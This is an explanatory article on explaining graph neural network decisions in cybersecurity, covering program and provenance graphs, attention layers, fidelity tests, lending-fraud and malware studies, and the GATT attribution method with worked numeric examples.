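# Explaining graph-level and subgraph-level decisions of graph neural networks in cybersecurity

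## How programs and system activity become graphs, and what explaining a verdict means

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between them. A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each node by repeatedly combining it with the vectors of its neighbours. Security researchers use GNNs to classify programs as harmless or malicious, to find functions with exploitable faults, and to detect attacks in records of a computer's activity. The GNN outputs a label and a probability, without reasons. Someone who has to act on the label, by deleting a file or disconnecting a server, usually wants to know which part of the program or record led to it. Explanation methods try to show this, mostly by marking a small part of the graph as decisive.

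### Programs and recorded activity as graphs

Most of these graphs come from program code. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to unpack and decrypt the file, translate its bytes into assembly code with a disassembler, and work out the possible orders of execution from that code. This is static analysis, because the program doesn't run. Dynamic analysis runs the program on an isolated machine and records its system calls, file changes and network traffic. It takes more resources and covers only what the program does during the run, but it works better on malware that disguises its code.

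Take a short invented program that decodes a hidden sixteen-byte address and then connects to it:

```
A:  mov  ecx, 0          start at the first byte
B:  cmp  ecx, 16         all sixteen done?
    jge  D               if so, jump to D
C:  sub  [buf+ecx], 7    decode one byte
    add  ecx, 1          move to the next
    jmp  B               back to the check
D:  call connect         contact the decoded address
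    ret                  stop
```

Each lettered group is a basic block, a run of instructions without a branch in the middle. In the control flow graph, the blocks are nodes and the possible jumps are edges: A→B, B→C, C→B and B→D. The decoding loop appears as a cycle between B and C.

A neural network also needs numbers at each node. Herath, Wakodikar and colleagues, in *CFGExplainer*, a method for explaining malware classifiers, describe every block by twelve counts, ten from its code and two from the node itself. Six of the twelve are enough to tell the invented blocks apart:

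| Block | Numeric constants | Arithmetic | Comparisons | Jumps | Calls | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The counts leave out the function name `connect`, so a block that called a harmless library function and then stopped would have the same row as D. If an explanation highlights D, an analyst will read it as "contacts a hidden server", but the model had only "one call, then the end" and D's place in the graph.

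A function call graph is coarser, with whole functions as nodes and calls as edges, so the invented program shrinks to one node with an edge to `connect`. *Graph Mining for Cybersecurity* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists malware detection as the main application of function call graphs. For vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker can exploit), researchers use graphs with more detail about the source code. An abstract syntax tree holds the grammatical structure, a program dependence graph links statements to the values and conditions they depend on, and a code property graph merges both with the control flow graph.

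A provenance graph records system activity. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its edges are events. For example, a browser writes a file, the file starts as a new process, and the process connects to an unknown address. An attack is a small connected part of a very large graph that mostly records ordinary activity.

### From node vectors to a verdict

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier designs fit a single scheme with two phases, message passing and readout. In every round of message passing, each node $v$ collects a message from every neighbour $u$ and then replaces its own vector $h_v$ with a new one:

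$$m_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_u, e_{uv}), \qquad h_v^{\text{new}} = U(h_v, m_v)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, $e_{uv}$ holds any features of the edge, and $M$ and $U$ are learned functions that may differ from round to round.

In a toy version, each node has a single number, its count of arithmetic instructions, and each round adds to it the numbers of all nodes with an edge into that node. Blocks A, B, C and D start at 0, 0, 2 and 0. After one round the values are 0, 2, 2 and 0, because C's value is added to B's. After two rounds they are 0, 4, 4 and 2, so D's number is now 2 even though D contains no arithmetic instructions. After $T$ rounds, a node's vector includes information from nodes up to $T$ steps away, so it no longer describes that node alone.

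The toy rule gives every neighbour the same say. A graph attention layer learns how much each message should count. In the original version, which Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Graph Attention Networks*, the layer first computes a score for each pair of a receiving node $i$ and a neighbour $j$:

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(\mathbf{a}^{\top}[\mathbf{W}h_i \,\|\, \mathbf{W}h_j]\right)$$

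The matrix $\mathbf{W}$ and the vector $\mathbf{a}$ are learned, $\|$ places two vectors end to end, and LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones. The softmax function then turns the scores at node $i$ into attention weights that are positive and add up to 1, and the new vector is the weighted sum (with $\sigma$ a further nonlinear function):

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)} \alpha_{ij}\mathbf{W}h_j\Big)$$

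In this layer, a node counts as its own neighbour. Suppose block B's scores are 0 for itself, 0 for A and 1.1 for C. The exponentials are 1, 1 and about 3, so the weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Layers usually run several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{a}$.

An attention weight is therefore a share within one neighbourhood. Block A has no incoming edge, so its weight on itself is 1 whatever the program does. Veličković and colleagues tested the layer only on node classification, and suggested in passing that the weights might help interpretability. Using these local shares to explain a verdict on a whole program takes further steps and assumptions.

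The original layer is also limited because it ranks shared neighbours in the same order for every receiver. *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2021) shows this by splitting $\mathbf{a}$ into the half that multiplies the receiver and the half that multiplies the neighbour, so that the score becomes LeakyReLU of a sum with one term for each. LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, so the neighbour's term alone determines the ranking. If C outranks A at block B, then C outranks A at every other node that has both as neighbours, and the receiver affects only how sharp the difference is. The fix, GATv2, applies $\mathbf{a}$ after the nonlinearity: $e_{ij} = \mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\mathbf{W}[h_i \| h_j])$. On an artificial lookup task in which each receiver must pick a different neighbour, a single-head original layer could not fit even its training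 data, while GATv2 reached 100% accuracy on training and test graphs. So in a model built from original layers, a high weight on C partly reflects a ranking that holds across the whole graph.

After the last round, the readout merges all node vectors into one vector for the graph, and a classifier turns that vector into probabilities. Gilmer and colleagues require that the readout's result not depend on the order in which the nodes are listed, and a plain sum satisfies this. In the toy program, the sum is 0 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. All of it comes from the two arithmetic instructions in C, but C's final value is only 4, the same as B's. Judging importance by the final node values would therefore give B as much credit as C, although B supplied no arithmetic.

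What the network merges depends on the task:

- **Node level.** The verdict concerns one node and needs no merging. In botnet detection the nodes are computers on a network, and the model labels each as infected or clean.
- **Subgraph level.** The verdict concerns a chosen part of the graph. Yan and colleagues describe an intrusion detector that cuts network traffic into subgraphs, one per session, and scores each for abnormality. That detector uses structural statistics, but a GNN can do the same job by applying the readout to the chosen nodes only.
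- **Graph level.** The readout covers every node, as when a model labels a whole program malicious from its function call graph.

Whether a model classifies nodes or whole graphs is partly the designer's choice. Yan and colleagues point out that traffic classifiers can treat each flow of data as a node, or treat each packet as a node and the whole flow as a graph. The choice changes how much there is to explain, because a graph-level verdict can depend on anything in the graph, while a node-level verdict after three rounds of message passing can depend only on what lies within three steps of the node.

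### Explanations, and two tests for them

An attribution is a score for each node, edge or feature that measures how much it contributed to a prediction. An explainer is a method that produces these scores or directly selects an explanation subgraph, the part of the input presented as the reason for the prediction. Scores can be turned into a subgraph by applying a cut-off. For example, CFGExplainer ranks the basic blocks, and the analyst sees the top 10%, 20% and so on. Most of the methods explain one verdict at a time and leave the trained model unchanged.

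There are two common ways to check a subgraph against the model, and Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) give formulas for both in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*. The retention test keeps only the explanation subgraph and asks whether the prediction survives. The removal test deletes the subgraph and asks whether the prediction changes. Write $f(G)_y$ for the probability that the model gives to its original verdict $y$ on graph $G$, $G^{m}$ for the explanation subgraph, and $G^{1-m}$ for what remains without it. For one graph,

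$$\text{retention score} = f(G)_y - f(G^{m})_y, \qquad \text{removal score} = f(G)_y - f(G^{1-m})_y$$

and papers report averages over many graphs. A good explanation has a low retention score and a high removal score. Many papers call the first fidelity-minus and the second fidelity-plus. A cruder variant ignores probabilities and counts how often the label flips. Sparsity, in the same survey, is the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out:

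$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of selected elements}}{\text{number of elements in the graph}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives the four-block program a 0.90 probability of being malicious, and an explainer selects the loop, B and C. This explanation does well on both the retention and removal tests. With only B and C as input, the probability is 0.84, so the retention score is 0.06. With only A and D, the probability is 0.35, so the removal score is 0.55 and the label flips to harmless. Sparsity is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

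Suppose the program has a second, identical loop that decodes a second address, and the full probability is 0.92. Keeping only the first loop still yields 0.84. Deleting it yields 0.88, because the copy remains, so the removal score drops to 0.04. This low score doesn't mean the explanation is wrong, because the first loop is sufficient for the verdict but not necessary. If a model instead responds only to a loop together with a network call, the call is necessary but not sufficient. Deleting it destroys the verdict, but keeping it alone does not preserve the verdict. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) uses the two scores as tests of necessity and sufficiency, and compares explainers only at equal sparsity. Equal sparsity matters because larger selections tend to score better on both tests.

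The scores also need a baseline. Yuan and colleagues ran both tests on artificial graphs whose class depends on a small planted pattern. Selecting 30% of the graph at random gave a removal score of 0.49, compared with 0.86 for the best explainer. On a set of film-review sentences turned into graphs, random selection scored only 0.09 and the best explainer 0.32. A removal score of 0.4 would therefore be worse than random selection on the first set but better than the best explainer on the second. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) argues that either score can also be misleading because cutting a graph can produce one unlike any in the training data.

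Figures for the size of an explanation are even harder to compare, because definitions differ. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) calls an explanation sparse when most of its attribution scores are close to zero. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) counts the changes needed to flip the prediction, making them in the explainer's order of importance and stopping at 100. Even a simple definition of sparsity, the fraction of the graph left out, can mislead, because a sparsity of 0.75 leaves one block to read in the invented four-block program and a thousand in a program with four thousand.

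### Faithful, correct, usable

Both tests concern faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed, whether or not the model was right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that faithfulness should not be measured by human judgement, because people who could tell how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation. They also reject human-made answer keys, because a wrong prediction needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one does, and they want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. No test measures faithfulness directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring it in language models an open problem, because the available proxies rest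 on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

An explanation can be faithful to the model without pointing to the code that is actually malicious or faulty. Checking whether it points to that code requires a reference explanation, an independently known answer such as the lines that a security patch changed. A mismatch may come from an error in the explainer or in the model. For example, if all the malware in a training set came from one compiler, which always opens a program with a block like A, a model could learn to recognise the compiler. A faithful explanation would then highlight A and miss the decoding loop. Warnecke and colleagues examined four deep-learning systems for detecting malware and vulnerabilities (none of them GNNs) and in every one found features that were unrelated to security but contributed strongly to predictions. Shokouhinejad and colleagues report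 malware models that separated files by whether they belonged to the operating system. A match with the reference doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, because an explainer that marked every decoding loop followed by a network call would match the malware analyst's notes whatever the model had computed.

A faithful explanation can still fail an analyst with limited time and many alerts if it is too long, takes too long to produce, or changes between runs. For one malicious Android program, Warnecke and colleagues found that one explainer marked 14 features as clearly relevant and another marked 2,048. The second explainer also needed about an hour for the largest program in the collection, and its top features for malicious PDF files changed from run to run.

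An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions explained by punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection with the model's reasoning. In the compiler case, highlighting block A is faithful but doesn't help an analyst trace an infection. For the developer who has to repair the classifier, however, it is the most useful explanation possible.

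## What the literature records: why explanation began with single nodes

In their 2023 survey of graph methods in cybersecurity, Yan and colleagues listed explanation as an open problem. They wanted explanations so that network managers could learn the traits of malicious traffic and the public would have more reason to trust a fact-check. But they wrote that the field's existing interpretation methods "only focus on node classification tasks (e.g., default user detection)" and "fail" on subgraph-level and graph-level tasks such as malware detection.

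By "fail", the survey probably means that researchers hadn't tried to explain malware verdicts, rather than that they had tried and done badly, because it cites no unsuccessful attempt. Its evidence on node-level explanation is two papers, both of which use attention weights to explain predictions about people who buy on credit.

### Two papers about borrowers

Despite its title, *A Semi-supervised Graph Attentive Network for Financial Fraud Detection* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments on predicting which users of the payment platform Alipay will fail to repay a consumer credit line, and which occupation a user has. The graph covers more than 100 million users, about 4 million of them labelled, and has four kinds of link. It links each user to friends, classmates and workmates, to apps, to words in the nicknames other people give them, and to words in their delivery addresses.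 The model learns attention weights for the neighbours within each kind of link, and another set for the four kinds.

To explain the default predictions, they pooled each app's weights across users and listed the top fifteen apps. These include seven peer-to-peer lending apps, one other financial app and three games, one of which ranks first. Wang and colleagues reason that lending apps increase a user's debts, while games and shopping use up the money for repaying them. Yan and colleagues found the list reasonable and thought it made the model easier to rely on.

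That is a judgement of plausibility, and a similar story could fit many lists. The other experiments give the list only indirect support. A model with app links alone predicted default better than a model with any other single kind of link, so apps probably did matter as a group. But a version without the neighbour weights did almost as well as the full model, with an AUC (the chance that a model scores a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter) of 0.798 against 0.807. Nobody removed the top apps to see whether predictions changed. The list also describes the model's behaviour over all users, so it can't explain why the model flagged a particular user.

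*Financial Defaulter Detection on Online Credit Payment* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explicitly defines its task as node classification. It uses a single network from Alibaba with 15 million nodes (users, merchants, phones and computers) and 169 million links. The model samples paths that start at the user being classified and follow one of eight patterns, such as a money transfer to a second user followed by a social tie to a third. It learns attention weights for the nodes and links along each path, and for the patterns.

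They then averaged the weights for three kinds of manually confirmed defaulter. For fraudsters, the model put most weight on immediate social contacts and shared devices. For "cash-out" users, who turn credit into cash through illegitimate deals, it put more weight on long chains of transfers and social ties. For unintentional defaulters, it put more weight on the users themselves. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that cash-out users lengthen the chains to escape regulation.

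Their results do allow a rough check on the weights. Among direct links, attention ranked social ties first, shared devices second and money transfers third. When they built versions of the model without one kind of link, the drops in AUC followed the same order. AUC fell from 0.953 by 0.024 without social ties, 0.019 without devices and 0.015 without transfers. This partly supports the weights as a ranking of three broad kinds of evidence. No experiment in the paper tests whether the weights along a path show why the model flagged a particular user, and none supports the abstract's claim that the model is as interpretable as tree-based methods.

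Yan and colleagues contrast node-level work, where people had offered explanations, with malware detection, where supposedly they had not. The node-level work included hardly any tests of those explanations.

### Whole graphs before 2023

Even that contrast is overstated, because the survey contains counterexamples. In their section on malware, Yan and colleagues describe a 2013 detector by Gascon and colleagues that classifies Android apps from their function call graphs and gives each subgraph a learned weight "to obtain interpretable results". The detector is a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, rather than a GNN. It still counts because the survey's sentence about interpretation methods isn't restricted to GNNs, and classifying an app from its whole call graph is a graph-level decision.

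The survey also cites *Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2021) and lists it in a table as graph-level work. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold and transfer digital money. Liu and colleagues turn the source code into a graph, compute one feature for the whole graph, and combine it with expert patterns, which are hand-written signs of known faults. The model outputs a weight for the graph feature and for each pattern. These weights explain the graph-level verdict, but coarsely. An auditor can check for a specific fault when an expert pattern has a high weight, but a high weight on the graph feature shows only that something in the contract's structure mattered. Other vulnerability researchers were by then marking individual statements in the code.

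For malware, CFGExplainer followed in 2022. It ranks a program's basic blocks by their contribution to the verdict on the whole program. That December, *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Cyber Malware Analysis* (Warmsley, Waagen and colleagues, 2022) compared several explainers on real malware, treating detection as classification of control flow graphs. Gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, scored better on fidelity and sparsity than perturbation-based methods, which alter parts of the graph and run the model again. The gradient-based methods also required less computation.

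Yan and colleagues may have written their survey too early to know of this comparison. It appeared in July 2023 but counts known vulnerabilities as of June 2022, so parts of the text were probably a year old by then. But they could have taken the 2013 and 2021 works into account, since their bibliography lists them.

Taken literally, then, the claim was already wrong when it appeared. It is more defensible as a description of where most of the effort had gone, and none of the counterexamples contradicts the part about subgraphs. Gascon, Liu, Warmsley and CFGExplainer all explain verdicts on whole programs, which is a different problem from explaining an alert about one stretch of activity in a much larger provenance graph.

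By 2025 explainability was getting more attention, at least for malware. Yan and colleagues had given interpretability part of a paragraph among the future directions. Shokouhinejad and colleagues put explainability in the title of their malware survey and gave it one of eight sections, which covers general methods, explainers made for GNNs, and existing applications in malware detection. The explanations they describe are parts of programs, such as anomalous subgraphs, irregular control flow and suspicious dependencies between API calls (a program's requests to the operating system or to libraries). The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the first covers all of cybersecurity and the second only malware, but the first did use malware as its example of a task without explanations.

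### Why nodes were the easier place to start

Yan and colleagues report the emphasis on nodes but give no reason for it. The causes therefore have to be inferred, although several likely ones are based on facts reported in the papers.

The best-documented reason for starting with single nodes is the size of the problem, since a graph-level verdict can depend on anything in the graph. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that looks for a small subgraph and a few node features that preserve a model's prediction. Ying and colleagues expect it to handle node-level verdicts even when the full graph is very large, because the region that can influence one node is usually small.

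Size matters because each added edge doubles the number of candidate explanations. A neighbourhood with 20 edges has about a million edge subsets. For a program graph with 4,000 edges, the number of subsets has more than 1,200 digits. Explainers use shortcuts in both cases, but a shortcut can go wrong in many more ways on the program graph.

A node's neighbourhood can be large, however. On Alipay, two steps through a popular app could lead to millions of other users. Zhong and colleagues designed their model to sample at most 100 paths for each of its eight patterns, so it uses no more than 800 paths for any one user. Function graphs, by contrast, can be small, since some functions have only a handful of basic blocks. The size argument therefore applies more to large programs than to graph-level tasks in general.

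In node classification, all influence on a prediction must also reach a single node. Ying and colleagues point out that a disconnected edge cannot affect that node, so an explanation tends to be one small connected piece around it. This does not hold in graph classification, because the readout collects vectors from the whole graph. They suggest keeping only the largest connected piece in fields where an explanation should be connected, such as chemistry, where it may be a single group of atoms. But if a malware classifier relies on a decoding loop in one part of a program and a network call in another, keeping only the largest piece could discard one of them. Ying and colleagues state the difference between the two tasks, but it is an inference that this difference steered security researchers towards nodes.

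Benchmarks probably reinforced the habit. Ying and colleagues present their method as suitable for any task on graphs, but the evidence in the paper is uneven:

| Dataset | Level of the task | What it contains | Evidence for the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | Node | A random graph with 80 planted five-node "houses" | Measured accuracy |
| BA-Community | Node | Two BA-Shapes graphs joined together | Measured accuracy |
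| Tree-Cycles | Node | A tree with 80 planted six-node rings | Measured accuracy |
| Tree-Grid | Node | A tree with planted three-by-three grids | Measured accuracy |
| MUTAG | Graph | 4,337 molecules | Selected examples |
| Reddit-Binary | Graph | 2,000 discussion threads | Selected examples |

Four of the six datasets are node-level, and only those four have scores. In BA-Shapes, a node's label indicates whether it sits at the top, middle or bottom of a house or outside the houses. The right explanation for a node in a house is the house itself, and accuracy measures how well the explainer's scores separate the edges of the planted shape from the others. The main results, an advantage over the alternatives of 17.1% on average and up to 43.0% on Tree-Grid, come entirely from such tests. Ying and colleagues also helped the explainer by setting the permitted size of the explanation to the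 size of the planted shape. For the molecules, they show that the method picks out carbon rings and two chemical groups known to cause mutations, which is encouraging, but they report no success rate.

Planted shapes can also be used in graph-level tasks. In 2020, Yuan and colleagues used artificial graphs with planted patterns for such a task. The early benchmarks help explain where the first measured results came from, but they didn't prevent anyone from measuring graph-level explanations.

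The structure of the available data was another reason explanation began with single nodes. A payment company has one network of accounts and must decide about each account separately, so each decision is about a node. Yan and colleagues list nearly all of their fraud papers as node-level. Of the seven malware papers in their table that use function call graphs, five are graph-level and two are subgraph-level. Several other papers in the table treat malware detection as a node-level task by making each file a node in a network of related files. Lenders also had a stronger motive to ask for explanations early. Wang and colleagues write that financial companies and their supervisors require interpretable models. They don't connect this requirement with the choice of nodes, but explanation research that began with lenders would naturally begin with accounts, which are nodes.

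Usable program data are harder to obtain. According to Shokouhinejad and colleagues, many malware collections publish extracted features that omit the flow of execution, so researchers have to build the graphs from the original program files. Access to those files is often restricted, especially for harmless programs. SOREL-20M, for example, has almost 10 million malicious files, but its harmless files are not available to outsiders. Shokouhinejad and colleagues also report that researchers often shrink large graphs before training because they need so much computation and memory. These obstacles slow the development of graph-level malware models, which in turn limits the need to explain their verdicts.

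A further obstacle is that malware labels usually apply to a whole file and do not identify the blocks that make it malicious, so there is no reference explanation to compare with. This is probably not the main reason for the emphasis on nodes, because the lending data had the same gap. Alipay's records showed who had defaulted but not which links pointed to the default. Zhong and colleagues had manual labels for three kinds of defaulter, but none for individual paths.

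The lending papers had an explanation that almost any reader could judge. Seven lending apps in a list of fifteen apps look like a sensible reason to expect missed payments, whether or not the model used them that way. Fifteen basic blocks full of arithmetic and jumps, however, mean little until a malware analyst has worked through them.

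## Turning attention weights into an explanation of a whole graph

The two lending studies averaged attention weights over many users and picked out the largest. To explain a model's decision about one program, an analyst needs a single score for each edge, but the model has a separate weight for that edge in every layer. The usual method has been to average an edge's weights over the layers, and over the heads if there are several. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, found few other methods in earlier work on GNNs, which mostly used attention as a baseline for other explainers. They argue that averaging leaves much of the information in the weights unused, and they propose a replacement, GATT.

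### Why the average misleads

Their example uses an artificial network in which some nodes are infected and the model predicts how far each node is from the nearest infected one. In a two-layer GAT (a network built from the original graph attention layers), the edge from node 40 to node 27 has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, for an average of 0.575.

The two weights do different jobs, however. In the second layer, node 40's message goes straight into node 27's final vector, with a share of 0.25. In the first layer, the message has a share of 0.9 in node 27's intermediate vector, but that vector then gets a share of only 0.25 in the final one, through node 27's weight on itself. The first-layer message therefore counts for 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and the edge's total is

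$$0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.475.$$

The average is also flawed because it doesn't depend on which node the verdict concerns. An edge gets the same average whether that node is next to it or is one that its messages never reach.

GATT works from the computation tree, which shows all the nodes that feed into one prediction. The node being explained is at the root, and the level below it holds its neighbours and the node itself. Each node in the tree branches in the same way, for as many levels as the model has layers. An edge near the root can appear several times, while an edge as far away as the model can reach appears only at the bottom. For each appearance, GATT multiplies the edge's attention weight by all the weights between it and the root. It then adds up these products.

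Nobody has to draw the tree to compute this. Let $A^{(m)}$ be the table of attention weights in layer $m$, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each sending node. In a model with $L$ layers, the score of the edge from $u$ to $w$ for a verdict on node $v$ is

$$\phi_v(u \to w) = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \left[A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(m+1)}\right]_{vw} A^{(m)}_{wu}$$

The product in brackets is the total weight of all paths from $w$ after layer $m$ to $v$ after the last layer. An edge in the last layer has no later layers to multiply by, so it counts with its own weight if it points at $v$ and as zero otherwise.

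### From one node to a whole program

For a graph-level model with a sum readout, Shin and colleagues extend GATT by treating every node as the target in turn and adding the scores:

$$\Phi(u \to w) = \sum_v \phi_v(u \to w)$$

In an invented example, a program has three blocks. Block 1 can continue to block 2 or jump to block 3, and block 2 continues to block 3. A two-layer model has the same attention weights in both layers. Block 1 receives a weight of 1.0 from itself. Block 2 receives 0.5 from block 1 and 0.5 from itself. Block 3 receives 0.1 from block 1, 0.6 from block 2 and 0.3 from itself.

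| Edge | Average weight | Score for block 1 | Score for block 2 | Score for block 3 | Whole program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.60 |
| 1→2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| 2→2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| 1→3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2→3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 3→3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Total | | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Edge 2→3 (0.6) ranks above edge 1→2 (0.5) under averaging but below it under the summed method. Edge 1→2 contributes 0.5 to block 2 in the last layer. In the first layer, it contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to block 2, through block 2's weight on itself, and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 to block 3. Its total over both layers is 1.05. Edge 2→3 contributes 0.6 in the last layer and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 in the first, for a total of 0.78. This total is lower because block 3 passes nothing on to other blocks.

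The order also depends on what the model is classifying. If it were classifying block 3 alone, 2→3 would be well ahead, at 0.78 to 0.30. To explain a decision about part of a graph, it would be natural to add only the scores of the chosen nodes, though Shin and colleagues don't test this.

The whole-program score also takes little computation. Summing over all targets requires only the column totals of the table of path weights, which can be computed in a single pass back through the layers. The work grows with the number of edges times the number of layers, so a program with tens of thousands of blocks is manageable.

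The total of 6 in the bottom row points to a serious limitation. What follows is a derivation from the formula and not a result that Shin and colleagues report. The weights on the messages that a node receives in one layer always add up to 1, so every row of $A^{(m)}$ adds up to 1. Products of such tables have the same property. The scores for each target node therefore add up to exactly 1 per layer, and with self-loops included

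$$\sum_{u,w} \Phi(u \to w) = \text{number of nodes} \times \text{number of layers}.$$

In this example, that is 3 × 2 = 6, whichever label the classifier assigns. If the classifier's two outputs were swapped, so that every malicious program was labelled harmless, each edge would keep the same score. GATT can show where information flowed, but not whether an edge counted for or against the label. The scores also don't depend on what a message contained, since a message full of zeros can have a high weight.

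Self-loops take 4.04 of the total attention weight of 6 in this example. They don't correspond to jumps in the program, so an explanation that shows only jumps leaves out about two thirds of the weight.

### How well the scores predict the model's behaviour

Shin and colleagues checked the scores by weakening one edge at a time and measuring how the prediction changed. They kept each edge but set its raw attention score (the input to the softmax) to zero, to avoid giving the model an unfamiliar graph.

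This is a milder intervention than the removal test. In the earlier example of block B, with raw scores of 0 for itself, 0 for A and 1.1 for C, zeroing C's score lowers its weight from 0.6 to 0.33, and zeroing A's changes nothing. Taken literally, the procedure would even strengthen an edge with a negative raw score. The test also changes the same weights that GATT uses, which probably favours attention-based methods over others. Averaging uses those weights too, so the comparison between GATT and averaging is fair.

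The table shows the correlation between an edge's score and the drop in the model's confidence, and the AUC for predicting whether the label changes, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Cora is a network of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations, and the task is to classify individual papers. The other two datasets have graph-level tasks. In MUTAG the task is to predict whether a molecule causes mutations, and in HIN it is to predict whether the person at the centre of a network of hospital contacts is a doctor or a nurse.

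| Dataset and model | Measure | GATT | Averaging | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, two-layer GAT | Correlation with confidence drop | 0.85 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| Cora, two-layer GATv2 | Correlation with confidence drop | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Cora, two-layer GAT | AUC for a changed label | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Cora, two-layer GATv2 | AUC for a changed label | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| MUTAG, three-layer GAT | AUC for a changed label | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
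| HIN, three-layer GAT | AUC for a changed label | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The evidence for GATT is strong when it is applied to the original GAT on single nodes. Across seven datasets and two model depths, its correlation lies between 0.69 and 0.88, while averaging the attention weights always gives a much lower one. Both parts of the method matter, but how much depends on the dataset and model. On a three-layer model for Pubmed, another citation network, leaving out the multiplication by later weights cuts the correlation from 0.85 to 0.42. On a two-layer model for Citeseer, a third citation network, leaving out that step hardly changes the correlation, but averaging an edge's appearances instead of adding them cuts it from 0.85 to 0.48.

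A high correlation can come from getting a few large effects right. On the largest network, which has 169,343 papers, the two-layer GAT has a correlation of 0.78, but the two full rankings of edges agree much less, with a Kendall's tau of only 0.20 (1 is perfect). An analyst could therefore trust the top of such a ranking more than the middle.

With GATv2, the correlation falls to between 0.03 and 0.27 over the same fourteen combinations. GATT usually still identifies the edges that change the label, but its scores are a poor measure of how much each edge affects the model's confidence. Shin and colleagues think the correlation is higher with the original layer because its fixed ranking of neighbours, which Brody and colleagues found, makes its weights more predictable. If so, the layer that is better at choosing neighbours has weights that are harder to interpret. Adding attention heads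 can also lower the correlation. On Pubmed, it fell from 0.85 to 0.60 when a three-layer GAT went from one head to eight.

There is much less evidence on whole graphs. It comes from two datasets, neither from security, and covers only one type of attention layer and one measure. On MUTAG, GATT is clearly useful and averaging is no better than chance. On HIN, GATT barely beats averaging, and neither would help much. Program graphs are often far larger than molecules, and these tests don't show whether results on them would be closer to those on MUTAG or HIN.

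### The dispute over attention in language models

Language-model researchers had already debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested models that process a text with a recurrent network, which takes the words in order and carries information from each to the next, and then use attention to weight the network's outputs. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

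Neither held consistently. On film reviews, Kendall's tau between the attention weights and gradient scores was about 0.37. For one negative review, Jain and Wallace moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and got practically the same output. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before weighting it, the correlation was about 0.65. They suspect the recurrent network is the cause, because it mixes the words before attention is applied, so a weight on "waste" is a weight on a blend of many words.

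Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the attention weights in a trained model can't be set freely. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without finding a model that would produce them. A second set of weights that gives the same output also doesn't make the first set wrong, unless the explanation has to be the only possible one.

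They proposed their own tests, the simplest of which is to retrain the model with all attention weights equal. For sorting news articles, this changed the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases and false alarms) from 0.964 to 0.960, and they concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". For recognising diabetes from hospital notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the weights helped on that task. In another test, they gave the weights to a simple model that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.75 with the original weights, 0.50 with weights from a model trained to disagree with the original, and 0.40 with equal weights.

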